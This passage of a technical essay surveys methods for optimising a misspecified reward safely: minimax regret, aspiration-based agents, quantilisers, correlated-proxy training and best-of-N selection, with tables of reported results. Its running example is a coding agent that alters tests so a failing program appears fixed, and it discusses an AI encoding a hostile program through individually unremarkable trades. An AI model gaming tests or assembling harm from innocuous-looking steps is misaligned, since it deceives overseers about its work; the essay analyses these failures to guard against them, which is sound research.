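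Their method alternates between two problems. The first is an ordinary linear program that finds the policy whose maximum regret over a short list of reward functions is smallest. The second searches for the reward function that causes this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The process stops when the search finds no reward function that causes more regret than those already listed. The search takes the most computation because it has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so exact solutions were practical only for small problems. A relaxed version that drops the yes-or-no requirement was much faster, and its error in the minimax regret was well under 10% on average.

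Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation required. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) starts from the result that the problem is intractable in general and proposes a faster way to list the policies that are best for some reward function. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that one can add up a policy's regret step by step when the decision problem is fixed.

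Regan and Boutilier think regret is worth the extra computation because it shows which parts of the reward function matter. Their system asks the user whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number, and each answer halves the range of possible values. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the regret-based method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two-thirds of the original uncertainty remained because the method didn't ask about rewards that couldn't affect the choice of policy.

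Another test of the regret-based method involved allocating computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. The method asked the user about 12% of them, compared with 68% for a similar method based on max-min, and its regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions. It also ended up with better worst-case values than the max-min method, because its questions were more informative. These are small problems with a user who answers truthfully, but the results suggest that a designer who can ask questions gains more from learning which uncertainties matter than from planning for all of them.

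### Aiming at a target

Another option is not to ask the agent to maximise anything. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent an "aspiration", a set of acceptable expected totals for one or more measured quantities. In one of their examples, the agent is told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. It has no reason to look for the cheapest fruit or to buy more than ten.

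At each step the agent works out which expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then picks an action fairly freely and, if that action alone would miss the target, randomises between it and others that would miss in the opposite direction. Suppose the target is an expected total of 6, the freely chosen action leads to 7, and another leads to 3. The agent takes the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. After seeing what happens, it sets a new aspiration for the rest of the task. Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure fulfils any feasible aspiration, assuming the agent has a correct model of its environment.

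The proof involves no adversary and no uncertainty set, and the argument for the design is also different. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, which presents the project behind the paper, starts from the worry that nobody may be able to specify an objective that is safe to maximise. It proposes giving the agent constraints instead and using the remaining freedom to satisfy general safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest several, such as staying close to a default policy learned from people, or avoiding states from which the agent could make the environment very unpredictable. They also value randomness, because an action picked at random from the adequate ones is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

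So aspiration-based agents don't need a max-min justification, but their guarantee covers the measured quantities and not true utility. In the failing-program example, suppose the designer asks for an average test score of 8. The agent can achieve this by always fixing the underlying cause, which has a true utility of 8. It can also achieve it by altering the tests two-thirds of the time and patching the crashing line the rest of the time, which has a true utility of about −5.3.

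A safety criterion has to separate the two, and closeness to ordinary behaviour isn't enough to do that. Among policies with an average score of 8, the one with the smallest KL divergence from γ alters the tests 38% of the time. Another 19% of the time it rewrites the faulty function, an action the proxy overrates by one point. Its true utility is about 0.2. The max-min answer under the exponential bound has the same form. With a target of 5, slightly above the programmers' own average of 4.04, the corresponding policy alters the tests about 6% of the time and has a true utility of about 3.8, roughly the same as imitation. The lower target avoids most of the damage, but choosing it requires knowing that 8 is too high and that 5 is low enough.

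## Does the guarantee survive long sequences of actions and unusual tasks?

Most of the agents discussed so far make a single choice. An agent that maintains a program for a year makes thousands, and many depend on how earlier ones turned out. The single-choice guarantee still applies if the "action" is a whole plan, γ is a distribution over the plans that ordinary people follow, and k limits the proxy's average error over those plans. Quantilising each choice as it comes up is much easier in practice, but it is a different policy with a far weaker guarantee.

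### Ten numbers instead of one

Taylor's 2015 post uses two independent games to show the difference between quantilising choices jointly and separately. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and γ is uniform. A 12.5%-quantiliser that treats the two numbers as one choice samples uniformly from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These pairs fill an eighth of the square of possible pairs, so each is 8 times as likely as under γ, and the expected hidden cost is at most 8 times as high. If the agent quantilises each game separately, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. These pairs fill 1/64 of the square, so if all the hidden cost lies there, the expected cost is 64 times as high as under γ.

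The agent that quantilises separately earns more on average (1.875 against 1.667), but only because it selects more strictly. If it sampled each number from the top 35%, its factor would also be 8 and it would earn about 1.65.

With n choices the factor is (1/q)<sup>n</sup>, so ten choices at q = 0.1 allow a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>. The table shows the game extended to ten numbers.

| Policy | Average proxy total | Largest factor on hidden cost |
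|---|---|---|
| Imitate γ | 5.0 | 1 |
| Top 79% at each step | 6.0 | 10 |
| Top 10% of whole plans | 6.6 | 10 |
| Top 10% at each step | 9.5 | 10<sup>10</sup> |

Sampling whole plans is the most effective way to use a factor of 10, but it scores only 1.6 points more than imitation. Nearly every plan drawn from γ mixes high and low numbers, so few totals are far above 5. With a hundred numbers, the top 10% of plans average about 55 out of 100. A tight cap on whole plans therefore keeps an agent close to ordinary performance on a long task made of independent parts.

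### When costs add up

Taylor also considered the case where the cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps. Quantilising each step multiplies that step's expected cost by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the expected total cost by at most 1/q, however many steps there are.

This additive-cost assumption greatly improves the guarantee. Suppose that the average error in the ten-number game is 0.02 per number, or 0.2 in total. If errors add up, the agent can sample each number from the top fifth and guarantee 8.0. A designer who knows only that the error of whole plans averages 0.2 can guarantee about 5.4, by sampling from the top third of plans. If that designer instead samples each number from the top fifth, the guarantee falls to about minus two million.

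Taylor gave an example in which the assumption fails. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and γ makes the two equally likely. A computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the trades encode a hostile AI, the result is a disaster. No single trade looks unusual, because each has a density ratio of at most 2, so adding up the harm trade by trade would imply that this agent is at most twice as harmful as γ. But γ would produce that exact sequence with probability only 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>.

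Taylor noted that quantilising each trade independently wouldn't produce the hostile program. The example shows only that an agent that did produce it would be acceptable under the additive assumption. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's formal paper gives a more ordinary example of this kind of harm, in which an agent is told to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. One sale doesn't cause a crash, but a long run might. Under γ, the chance of twenty sales in a row is about one in a million, but an agent that always sells makes them certain.

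In the failing-program example, the increase in risk depends on how many alterations it takes to do harm. The quantiliser derived earlier alters the tests one time in thirty, while ordinary programmers do so one time in fifty. Over ten bugs, the quantiliser has a 29% chance of altering the tests at least once, compared with 18% for the programmers. If one alteration is enough to do harm, the quantiliser is about 1.6 times as likely as the programmers to cause it. If the harm requires all ten, it remains extremely unlikely, but the quantiliser is about 165 times as likely to cause it.

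Taylor's intuition was that quantilising independent choices is usually safe. Taylor asked for an assumption about costs that would permit this while still ruling out the share-trading agent. One candidate is that each separate harm depends on at most m of the choices. For independent steps, the factor is then at most (1/q)<sup>m</sup>, however long the sequence. With m = 2 and q = 0.1, it is 100. The hostile program's harm depends on a million choices, so the assumption excludes it only if the designer has reason to believe that m is small.

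### Sampling a plan one piece at a time

Gillen considered it impractical to sample a whole plan at once, because an agent has to react to what happens. To keep the guarantee for whole plans, he proposed working out the best distribution over them and then sampling from it in pieces, each conditional on the pieces already sampled.

Taylor's two numbers show how this works. The probability of a first choice x should be

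p(x) = γ(x) × P(the whole plan makes the top fraction | x) / q

If the first number x is above 0.5, the second must be at least 1.5 − x, which happens with probability x − 0.5. For example, the second must be at least 0.9 if the first is 0.6, but only at least 0.55 if the first is 0.95. So the agent draws its first number with density 8(x − 0.5), then draws the second uniformly from the range between 1.5 − x and 1. The density ratios of the two steps are 8(x − 0.5) and 1/(x − 0.5), and their product is always 8, so the agent can select harder at one step only by selecting less at the other.

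A planner could draw the pieces in any order, and Gillen suggests working backwards from the goal through intermediate states. The conditional probability in the formula is difficult to work out, because the agent has to know what share of a first step's continuations will end up in the top fraction in order to choose that step correctly.

A commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that individually likely actions can form a very unlikely plan, and suspected that exact factorisations of the space of plans are rare. Gillen agreed that the final distribution might be hard to factorise, but hoped to prove that some approximations leave q the same or nearly the same. He hadn't yet worked on this.

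Small errors can matter here because they multiply. If each conditional probability is up to 10% too high, a ten-step plan may be 2.6 times too likely, and a hundred-step plan nearly 14,000 times. Gillen's fallback is rejection sampling, in which the agent draws plans from the approximate distribution and discards some so that the rest follow the correct distribution. This works because the agent can easily compute the correct probability of a finished plan, which is its probability under γ divided by q if the plan meets the cutoff. But with errors of that size, the agent might have to draw thousands of plans for each one it keeps.

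### Quantilal control

Kosoy instead built an additive assumption into the problem. In a post from April 2018, listed on the topic page *Quantilization*, Kosoy considers a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions and known probabilities of moving between states. Each state has a proxy reward R(s) and an unknown penalty, and both add up over time, with later steps usually counting for less.

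What matters is then the share of its time that the agent spends in each state, weighted in the same way. Write Z<sub>p</sub>(s) for that share under the policy p and Z<sub>γ</sub>(s) for the share under ordinary behaviour. The guarantee is

E<sub>s∼Z<sub>p</sub></sub>[R(s)] − k × max<sub>s</sub> Z<sub>p</sub>(s)/Z<sub>γ</sub>(s)

This is the single-choice formula with visits to states in place of probabilities of actions. Kosoy calls a policy that maximises it "quantilal". Such a policy needn't sample from the top fraction of anything, because an agent can't freely choose how often it visits each state. For example, a robot may have to cross a low-scoring corridor to reach its workbench.

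If the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor each time, some quantilal policy chooses actions based only on the current state, as an ordinary optimal policy does. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose them at random, and which policy is quantilal depends on where the agent starts, because the starting point affects how often ordinary behaviour reaches each state. The method in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* finds such a policy in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), so quantilising here is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

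The number of steps no longer appears in the formula, but a long sequence can still produce an enormous ratio. Suppose the only way to reach a room is to take one particular turn at each of ten junctions, and people take each of those turns one time in ten. They reach the room once in 10<sup>10</sup> trips, so a policy that always goes there has a ratio of 10<sup>10</sup>.

That ratio is a proper warning, but the formula gives it only if the list of states distinguishes the room from everywhere else. In the share-trading example, if a state records only the price and the latest trade, the formula doesn't reflect the danger because the file is left out. Including the file fixes this but creates at least 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, which makes an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states too slow to use.

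### Tasks that nobody has done

Altair's question about cutting off the top of the distribution drew another answer besides Gillen's. It accepts that taking a 99th-percentile action is fine for stacking blocks, if the disasters are all at the 99.99th percentile. But someone who wants an AI to cure cancer, or to supervise the training of a superhuman AI, wants it to do something unlikely, and can't also restrict it to likely things. Choosing a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row doesn't help, since the result is nothing like a 99th-percentile plan and soon leaves the territory where the guarantee means much. (The answer leaves open that moderation at each step might have other benefits that nobody understands yet.)

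Suppose that one plan in a million under γ cures the disease, that a cure is worth 100 points, and that the proxy gives every other plan zero. An agent whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q succeeds with probability at most 10<sup>−6</sup>/q. To be sure of success it needs q = 10<sup>−6</sup>, and its guarantee is

100 − 1,000,000 × k

This is positive only if k is below 0.0001. Making the agent less ambitious doesn't raise that threshold, because aiming for a 50% chance of success, for example, halves both the penalty and the reward. If k is above the threshold, an agent following the max-min rule will imitate γ and almost certainly fail.

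The bound also does little to limit the proxy's error on the plans that matter. Apparent cures are so rare under γ that a proxy could be wrong about every one of them and still look very accurate on ordinary medical research.

A 2021 post listed on *Quantilization* measures this much selection in bits. It argues that a quantiliser performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. Roughly, if one strategy in a million is good enough, an optimiser can search a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies and output the position of a good one, which takes about 20 bits. The post concludes that quantilisers are a failure, because MIRI had already found it unsatisfactory to control an AI by limiting its output. But the equivalence applies only to proxy scores. An optimiser that always picks the same strategy has no useful cap on its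 density ratio, so it can match a quantiliser's score without having its guarantee. The bit count still shows how fast the guarantee weakens, since each extra bit of selection doubles the penalty.

An agent that samples from γ also needs about a million draws to find one plan in the top millionth, which is a practical problem. A suggestion in the discussion of Taylor's 2015 post avoids this by training the agent against a second system, which bets on whether an action came from the agent or from γ. If a wrong bet loses 1/q times what a right one wins, betting on the agent is profitable only for actions that the agent makes more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. Training the agent until such bets are no longer profitable would enforce the cap, provided that the second system is good at spotting those actions. This makes a small q easier to reach but doesn't change the penalty.

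### A better γ, or a tighter k

A designer could look for a base distribution in which cures are more common. If one plan in a hundred succeeds, q can be 0.01 and the penalty is only 100 times k, where k is now the average error under the new distribution. That error may be much larger. Suppose the designer conditions a generative model on exceptional research, so that it produces only plans of that kind. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 meets that condition, conditioning makes those plans 10,000 times as likely, and the average error may grow by the same factor. Quantilising at q = 0.01 would then bring the total factor back to a million. The new γ helps only if the designer has separate evidence that the proxy is accurate on exceptional research, for example from past projects whose results people have followed for years.

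One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* said that if the base distribution really is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering, quantilisers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from imitation. Curing cancer doesn't meet the second condition, because it needs a great deal of filtering.

Abram Demski's "recursive quantilisers" would have the system help supply γ. In one version, the designer draws two question-answering systems from the current distribution, asks one for a safe base distribution and the other for a way of scoring, and quantilises with these to obtain a new question-answering system. Training then distils the result into a fast model, and the process repeats. Each round's guarantee is relative to a base that an earlier system proposed, so it offers little protection if that proposal was bad. Even if every round used the previous one's output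 as its base, six rounds with a cap of 10 would together allow a factor of a million relative to the first base.

To guarantee half the value of the cure, k must be at most 0.00005. Even if errors can't exceed 100 points, establishing a bound this tight again takes about six million labels, each of which means judging how an entire research programme turned out. As with rare errors on single actions, checking the quantiliser's own proposals takes far fewer labels, but people can't easily tell whether a new treatment works without trying it.

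The additive-cost assumption allows a much smaller penalty. A one-in-a-million plan might consist of six one-in-ten choices, such as which protein to target and which compound to test. If the proxy can identify the right tenth at each step, and if errors add up across steps, the agent can quantilise each choice at q = 0.1, which gives a penalty of 10k instead of 1,000,000k. The designer could also estimate k from ordinary laboratory decisions, which are far more common than cures. But a chemist can make a poison entirely from routine reactions, and errors measured one reaction at a time would not include the poison's harm.

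## What happens when policies are trained against the worst plausible reward?

A designer who can't measure the average size of a proxy's error may still have good reason to think that the proxy is correlated with the true utility over ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) based a model of reward hacking on such a correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) then trained agents against the worst true reward that the correlation allows, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

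### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above zero, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The reference policy has the same role as γ. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help smooth the flow among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. As long as the cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

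Laidlaw and colleagues reject two stricter accounts of a good proxy. Earlier researchers had looked for proxies that no optimiser could hack, and found that only rescaled copies of the true reward qualify. Others had limited the error in every state, but Laidlaw and colleagues find that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Requiring only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a reference policy allows such errors in states which that policy rarely or never visits. The correlation also doesn't depend on the zero point or units of the true reward.

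Their remedy, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

E<sub>p</sub>[U] − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The χ² divergence compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, giving less weight to later steps. The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares only the probabilities of actions, so it can stay low even when small changes in action lead to very different states. ORPO's penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues report that ORPO prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four realistic settings, including RLHF.

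### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO optimises one fixed proxy and penalises departures from a reference policy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and look for the policy whose worst-case return across those rewards is highest.

Measure the proxy U and the true utility V in standard deviations from their averages under γ, so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The uncertainty set contains every such V whose correlation with U is r. (This fixes the root-mean-square error at √(2 − 2r), so the set is a part of the one that a root-mean-square bound would allow.) Liu and colleagues show that the original mean and spread of V affect the size of the guarantee but not which policy is best. Every member of the set has the form

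V = rU + √(1 − r²) × W

where W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under γ, and is uncorrelated with U. The adversary's only choice is W.

The constraints on W are averages under γ, whereas the policy's value is an average under p. A change of measure puts both in the same terms. If L = p/γ is the density ratio, then E<sub>p</sub>[W] = E<sub>γ</sub>[L × W], so the adversary wants W to be low where L is high. Some of the variation in L simply follows U, and W can't exploit that part because it is uncorrelated with U. Write g for E<sub>p</sub>[U], the policy's gain in proxy score. The rest of the variation in L then has a root-mean-square size of √(χ² − g²). The adversary's best W is that remainder with its sign reversed, rescaled to standard deviation 1. This gives

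guaranteed improvement over γ = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

in standard deviations of true utility. The worst-case reward itself is

V(a) = r × U(a) − √(1 − r²) × (L(a) − 1 − g × U(a))/√(χ² − g²)

An action therefore gets a low worst-case value if the policy takes it more often than its proxy score would explain. Liu and colleagues reach the same formulas with Lagrange multipliers. The set of allowed rewards isn't convex, so the problem could have had several local minima, but they show that it reduces to minimising a linear function over a sphere, where there is only one minimum.

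Suppose r = 0.4 and the policy's proxy gain is one standard deviation, so g = 1. If χ² = 1, the remainder is zero and the guaranteed improvement is 0.4. If χ² = 4, the guaranteed improvement is 0.4 − 0.917 × √3, or about −1.19. Both policies have the same average proxy score. The policy with χ² = 1 changes each action's probability exactly in line with its score. The policy with χ² = 4 also favours some actions for reasons unrelated to the score, and the adversary can give those actions low true reward.

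The guarantee is positive only if χ² is below g²/(1 − r²), which is about 1.19 in this example. ORPO's objective, in the same standardised units, changes sign at the same point. The two methods therefore identify the same policies as sure to beat the reference policy, but they rank policies differently.

When U is uniform under γ and r = 0.4, no quantiliser is guaranteed to beat imitation. Even sampling from the top half of actions could do 0.11 standard deviations worse than imitation. The best policy guarantees an improvement of 0.24 standard deviations. Its density ratio rises linearly with the proxy score, as it does under the root-mean-square bound, and only the lowest-scoring 7 or 8% of actions get no probability. When r = 0.9, the best policy drops roughly the lower half of actions and guarantees an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

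In the failing-program example, one rare action, altering the tests, is such an outlier that it lowers the correlation between U and V to only 0.16. With r = 0.16, the max-min agent never hands the bug to a colleague and alters the tests about 8% of the time. Its average true utility is 4.24, compared with 3.84 for imitation. This improvement exactly equals the guaranteed one.

But a small labelled sample might contain no altered tests, in which case its correlation would be about 0.95. A designer who used that figure would get an agent that alters the tests about a third of the time and averages only 1.9. That agent is hacking its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the designer applied the max-min rule correctly to the data.

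### Training the agents

The density ratio is the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody can list every state of a realistic environment. Liu and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's, and calculate the ratio from its output. They then improve the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and repeat. They prove that the sampling error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

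They found that the original ORPO code updated its discriminator so little that it hardly learned to distinguish the two policies. They therefore compared their method with both the original ORPO and a version whose discriminator trains for longer. This separates the effect of the max-min objective from that of better estimation.

They also tested a linear version of their method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. This assumption makes the uncertainty set smaller, and the weights the adversary chooses show which features leave a policy most exposed.

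The experiments use five environments:

- Traffic: self-driving cars merge into human traffic. The proxy counts speed where the true reward counts commuting time.
- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- Glucose: the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy measures the patient's expected costs, and the true reward measures the risk to health.
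- Tomato watering: the agent waters plants on a grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- RLHF: the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

Liu and colleagues trained their policies with five random seeds in each environment, using only the proxy reward.

### Did the true reward improve?

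The table gives each policy's average true return, with its proxy return in brackets. Higher is better throughout, and the true returns for glucose are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1,004 (1,474) | −12.0 (−12.0) | −79.7 (−118) | 5.96 (6.37) | 15.97 (−0.29) |
| ORPO | −666 (1,543) | −12.8 (−10.6) | −49.7 (−67.5) | 9.10 (9.10) | 16.51 (−0.23) |
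| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 (1,501) | −11.1 (−11.1) | −48.3 (−59.6) | 7.96 (7.96) | – |
| Max-min | −750 (1,547) | −11.0 (−11.0) | −48.2 (−66.4) | 8.24 (8.24) | 16.32 (−0.21) |
| Linear max-min | −675 (1,522) | −9.9 (−5.9) | – | – | – |
| Five-model ensemble | – | – | – | – | 16.12 (−0.17) |

The max-min policy beat the reference policy in all five environments. The original ORPO beat the reference policy in only four, because its policy hacked the pandemic reward. However, ORPO had a higher true return than the max-min policy in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF. In traffic, the max-min policy had a slightly higher proxy return than ORPO but a clearly lower true return, even though the max-min method is designed to prevent reward hacking.

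In the traffic and tomato-watering environments, the max-min policy did better than ORPO with longer discriminator training, and it did about the same in the pandemic and glucose environments. The linear version had the best true return in the pandemic environment and came close to ORPO in traffic.

It counts in favour of the max-min method that Liu and colleagues chose its setting without looking at the true return. ORPO's setting came from a search for the best true return, which they point out a designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't do.

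The ensemble in the last row represents an older approach, which combines the scores of several reward models so that any one model's errors matter less. Liu and colleagues averaged five models, all fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model with different random seeds. The resulting policy had the highest proxy return and the smallest improvement in true return. The method comes from a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging is not a max-min rule. Scoring each answer by its lowest reward from any model would be closer, but with only five closely related models it would give little protection against shared errors.

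### Did the worst case improve?

Worst-case returns are very different. They are measured in standard deviations of true reward under the reference policy and calculated with the r chosen for each environment.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 | −1.09 | – |
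| Max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |
| Linear max-min | −11,900 | −682,000 | – | – | – |

The max-min policy has the best figure everywhere except in tomato watering, and its advantage is very large in the pandemic environment. But every figure is negative, whereas the reference policy would score zero in each column because its proxy gain and χ² are both zero. None of the trained policies was therefore guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, even where true return did improve. A perfect solution to the max-min problem could never score below zero, since the agent could always follow the reference policy, so training evidently didn't find one.

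Some figures are also so large that it is unclear how to read them. For ORPO to score −5.31 million in the pandemic environment with r = 0.7, χ² must be about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. A value that large depends on a neural network's estimates of enormous density ratios. The result suggests that ORPO's policy moved well outside familiar behaviour, but not that any realistic reward would make it five million standard deviations worse.

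The linear version achieved positive guarantees of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic environment over the smaller uncertainty set. These hold only if the true reward is a non-negative combination of the proxy's own features, which it isn't in either environment. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the true reward's actual features, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

### The yardstick and the choice of r

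The max-min method is designed to maximise worst-case return, while ORPO maximises something else. Better worst-case returns therefore show that the training worked to some extent, but they are weak evidence that the method protects against the errors real proxies have.

In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels for the traffic and pandemic environments, then measured how well each policy did on the resulting rewards. The max-min policy had the highest average performance and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlation levels. These rewards weren't chosen to hurt a particular policy, so the result suggests that training against the worst case can also help with ordinary misspecification. But the test covers only rewards built from a few features that Liu and colleagues selected.

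As under Taylor's bound, a policy that enters a state the reference policy never visits has no guarantee. The worst-case figures leave out behaviour in such states, and its frequency is reported separately. In traffic, this exclusion favours ORPO, which spent about 0.04% of its time in them, while the max-min policy spent none.

In tomato watering, the comparison depends on whether the worst case includes unvisited states. Without them, ORPO with longer discriminator training has the better worst case, −1.09 against −1.37 for the max-min policy, but it enters unvisited states about three times as often. The max-min policy does better only if those states could be worse than about 13,500 standard deviations below average. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator found no unvisited states, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been unable to recognise rare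 events.

The value of r is a larger problem. It is supposed to describe the proxy, and it is as hard to know as any other bound on the error. Liu and colleagues trained policies with values from 0.1 to 0.9 and selected r by worst-case return rather than measuring it. This gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for tomato watering and RLHF. They calculated each policy's worst case with the r used to train it, and a higher r usually makes that test easier because it gives the adversary less freedom. In tomato watering they used 0.4 even though 0.2 had a better worst-case return (−0.72, against −1.37 for 0.4). The policy trained with 0.4 spent much less time in unvisited states.

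Their full results show how much depends on this choice. The next table shows how many of the nine max-min policies in each environment had a lower true return than the reference policy.

| Environment | Worse than the reference policy | Values of r that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 of 9 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 6 of 9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose | 6 of 9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato | 4 of 9 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

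Twenty-three of the 36 policies trained against the worst plausible reward still hacked the proxy, as Laidlaw and colleagues define the term. Many of these failures happened at low values of r, where the method should rely on the proxy least and stay closest to the reference policy. This again points to a problem with the training rather than with the max-min rule. In each of these four environments, though, the selected value of r had the best or second-best true return of the nine values.

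If the designer can label some of the reference policy's behaviour, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from the labels and using the lower end of the confidence interval. With 100 labels and a sample correlation of 0.4, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. The calculation assumes roughly normal data, so the interval would give little warning of a rare outlier like altering the tests. Liu and colleagues also propose choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all values of r, but haven't tried this.

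### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers of language models can also optimise a proxy without further training, by using a reward model to pick the best of N answers from a reference model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed this method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assuming that the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on the reference model's answers to a given prompt. This is the root-mean-square bound with k = ε. They also assume that the proxy and true rewards lie in a known range.

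They first ask how well any method could do. They compare it with a better target policy, and define that policy's coverage C as the average density ratio of the answers it gives, which equals 1 + χ². They prove that for every method there is some case, within the error limit, where it falls short of a target policy with coverage at most C by at least

¼ × √C × ε

for any attainable C of 16 or more. With ε = 0.02 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.05. Without the factor of ¼, this expression is the penalty k√(1 + χ²) from the root-mean-square bound. A cleverer way of using the same reward model therefore can't remove that penalty, although it might reduce it by a constant factor.

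Huang and colleagues prove that choosing the best of N answers can achieve the best possible regret if N is well chosen and the density ratio, which measures how much likelier the target policy makes an answer than the base policy does, is bounded for every answer. If only the average ratio is bounded, the method's regret guarantee is worse than the best possible. In both cases, performance can deteriorate once N is too large.

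In the uniform example, the guaranteed reward falls sharply when the best is taken from too many draws. With a root-mean-square error of 0.02, the best of 26 draws guarantees 0.890, close to the 0.894 that is the most any policy can guarantee. The best of 1,000 guarantees only 0.55, and the best of 10,000 guarantees −0.41. Between 1,000 and 10,000 draws, the average proxy score hardly rises, but the penalty roughly triples.

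As an alternative, they propose a method that draws many answers and randomly rejects some, so that the final choice follows the best policy under a χ² penalty. They prove that its regret is optimal up to a constant factor and doesn't increase with N. In one experiment, on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy levelled off.

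Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a more favourable account of best-of-N. Block is an author of both papers. They note that in the earlier experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the more complicated method, or needed fewer samples to do as well. They trace the gap between theory and practice to two assumptions:

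- Mean squared error depends on the scale of the reward model, although the choice of answer doesn't. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so a true numerical reward may not even exist. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model and the true preferences disagree about two answers from the reference model.
- Average true reward is hard to interpret for the same reason. They replace it with the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better than one drawn from the reference model, with ties counting as half.

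Under these assumptions, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N has an optimal win rate, and that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse. They describe the two sets of results as compatible because the results concern different measures of error and success. A large N can still lead to reward hacking, so they choose a number M and penalise a policy by the amount its probabilities exceed M times the reference model's. They prove that the resulting method stays optimal and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. A policy that avoids this penalty has a density ratio of at most M everywhere. By Taylor's argument, the policy with the highest average proxy score under that cap is the quantiliser with q = 1/M.

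The win rate measures how often an answer is better, but not by how much. In the failing-program example, U and V disagree about a pair of responses only when exactly one response alters the tests, which happens in about 4% of pairs. The win rate is highest at N = 7, at about 75%, and the agent then alters the tests 13% of the time. With N = 100, it alters them 87% of the time and the win rate drops to 14%. If altering the tests were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the pairwise error and these win rates would stay the same, but the average true utility with N = 7 would fall from about 4.1 to about −126.
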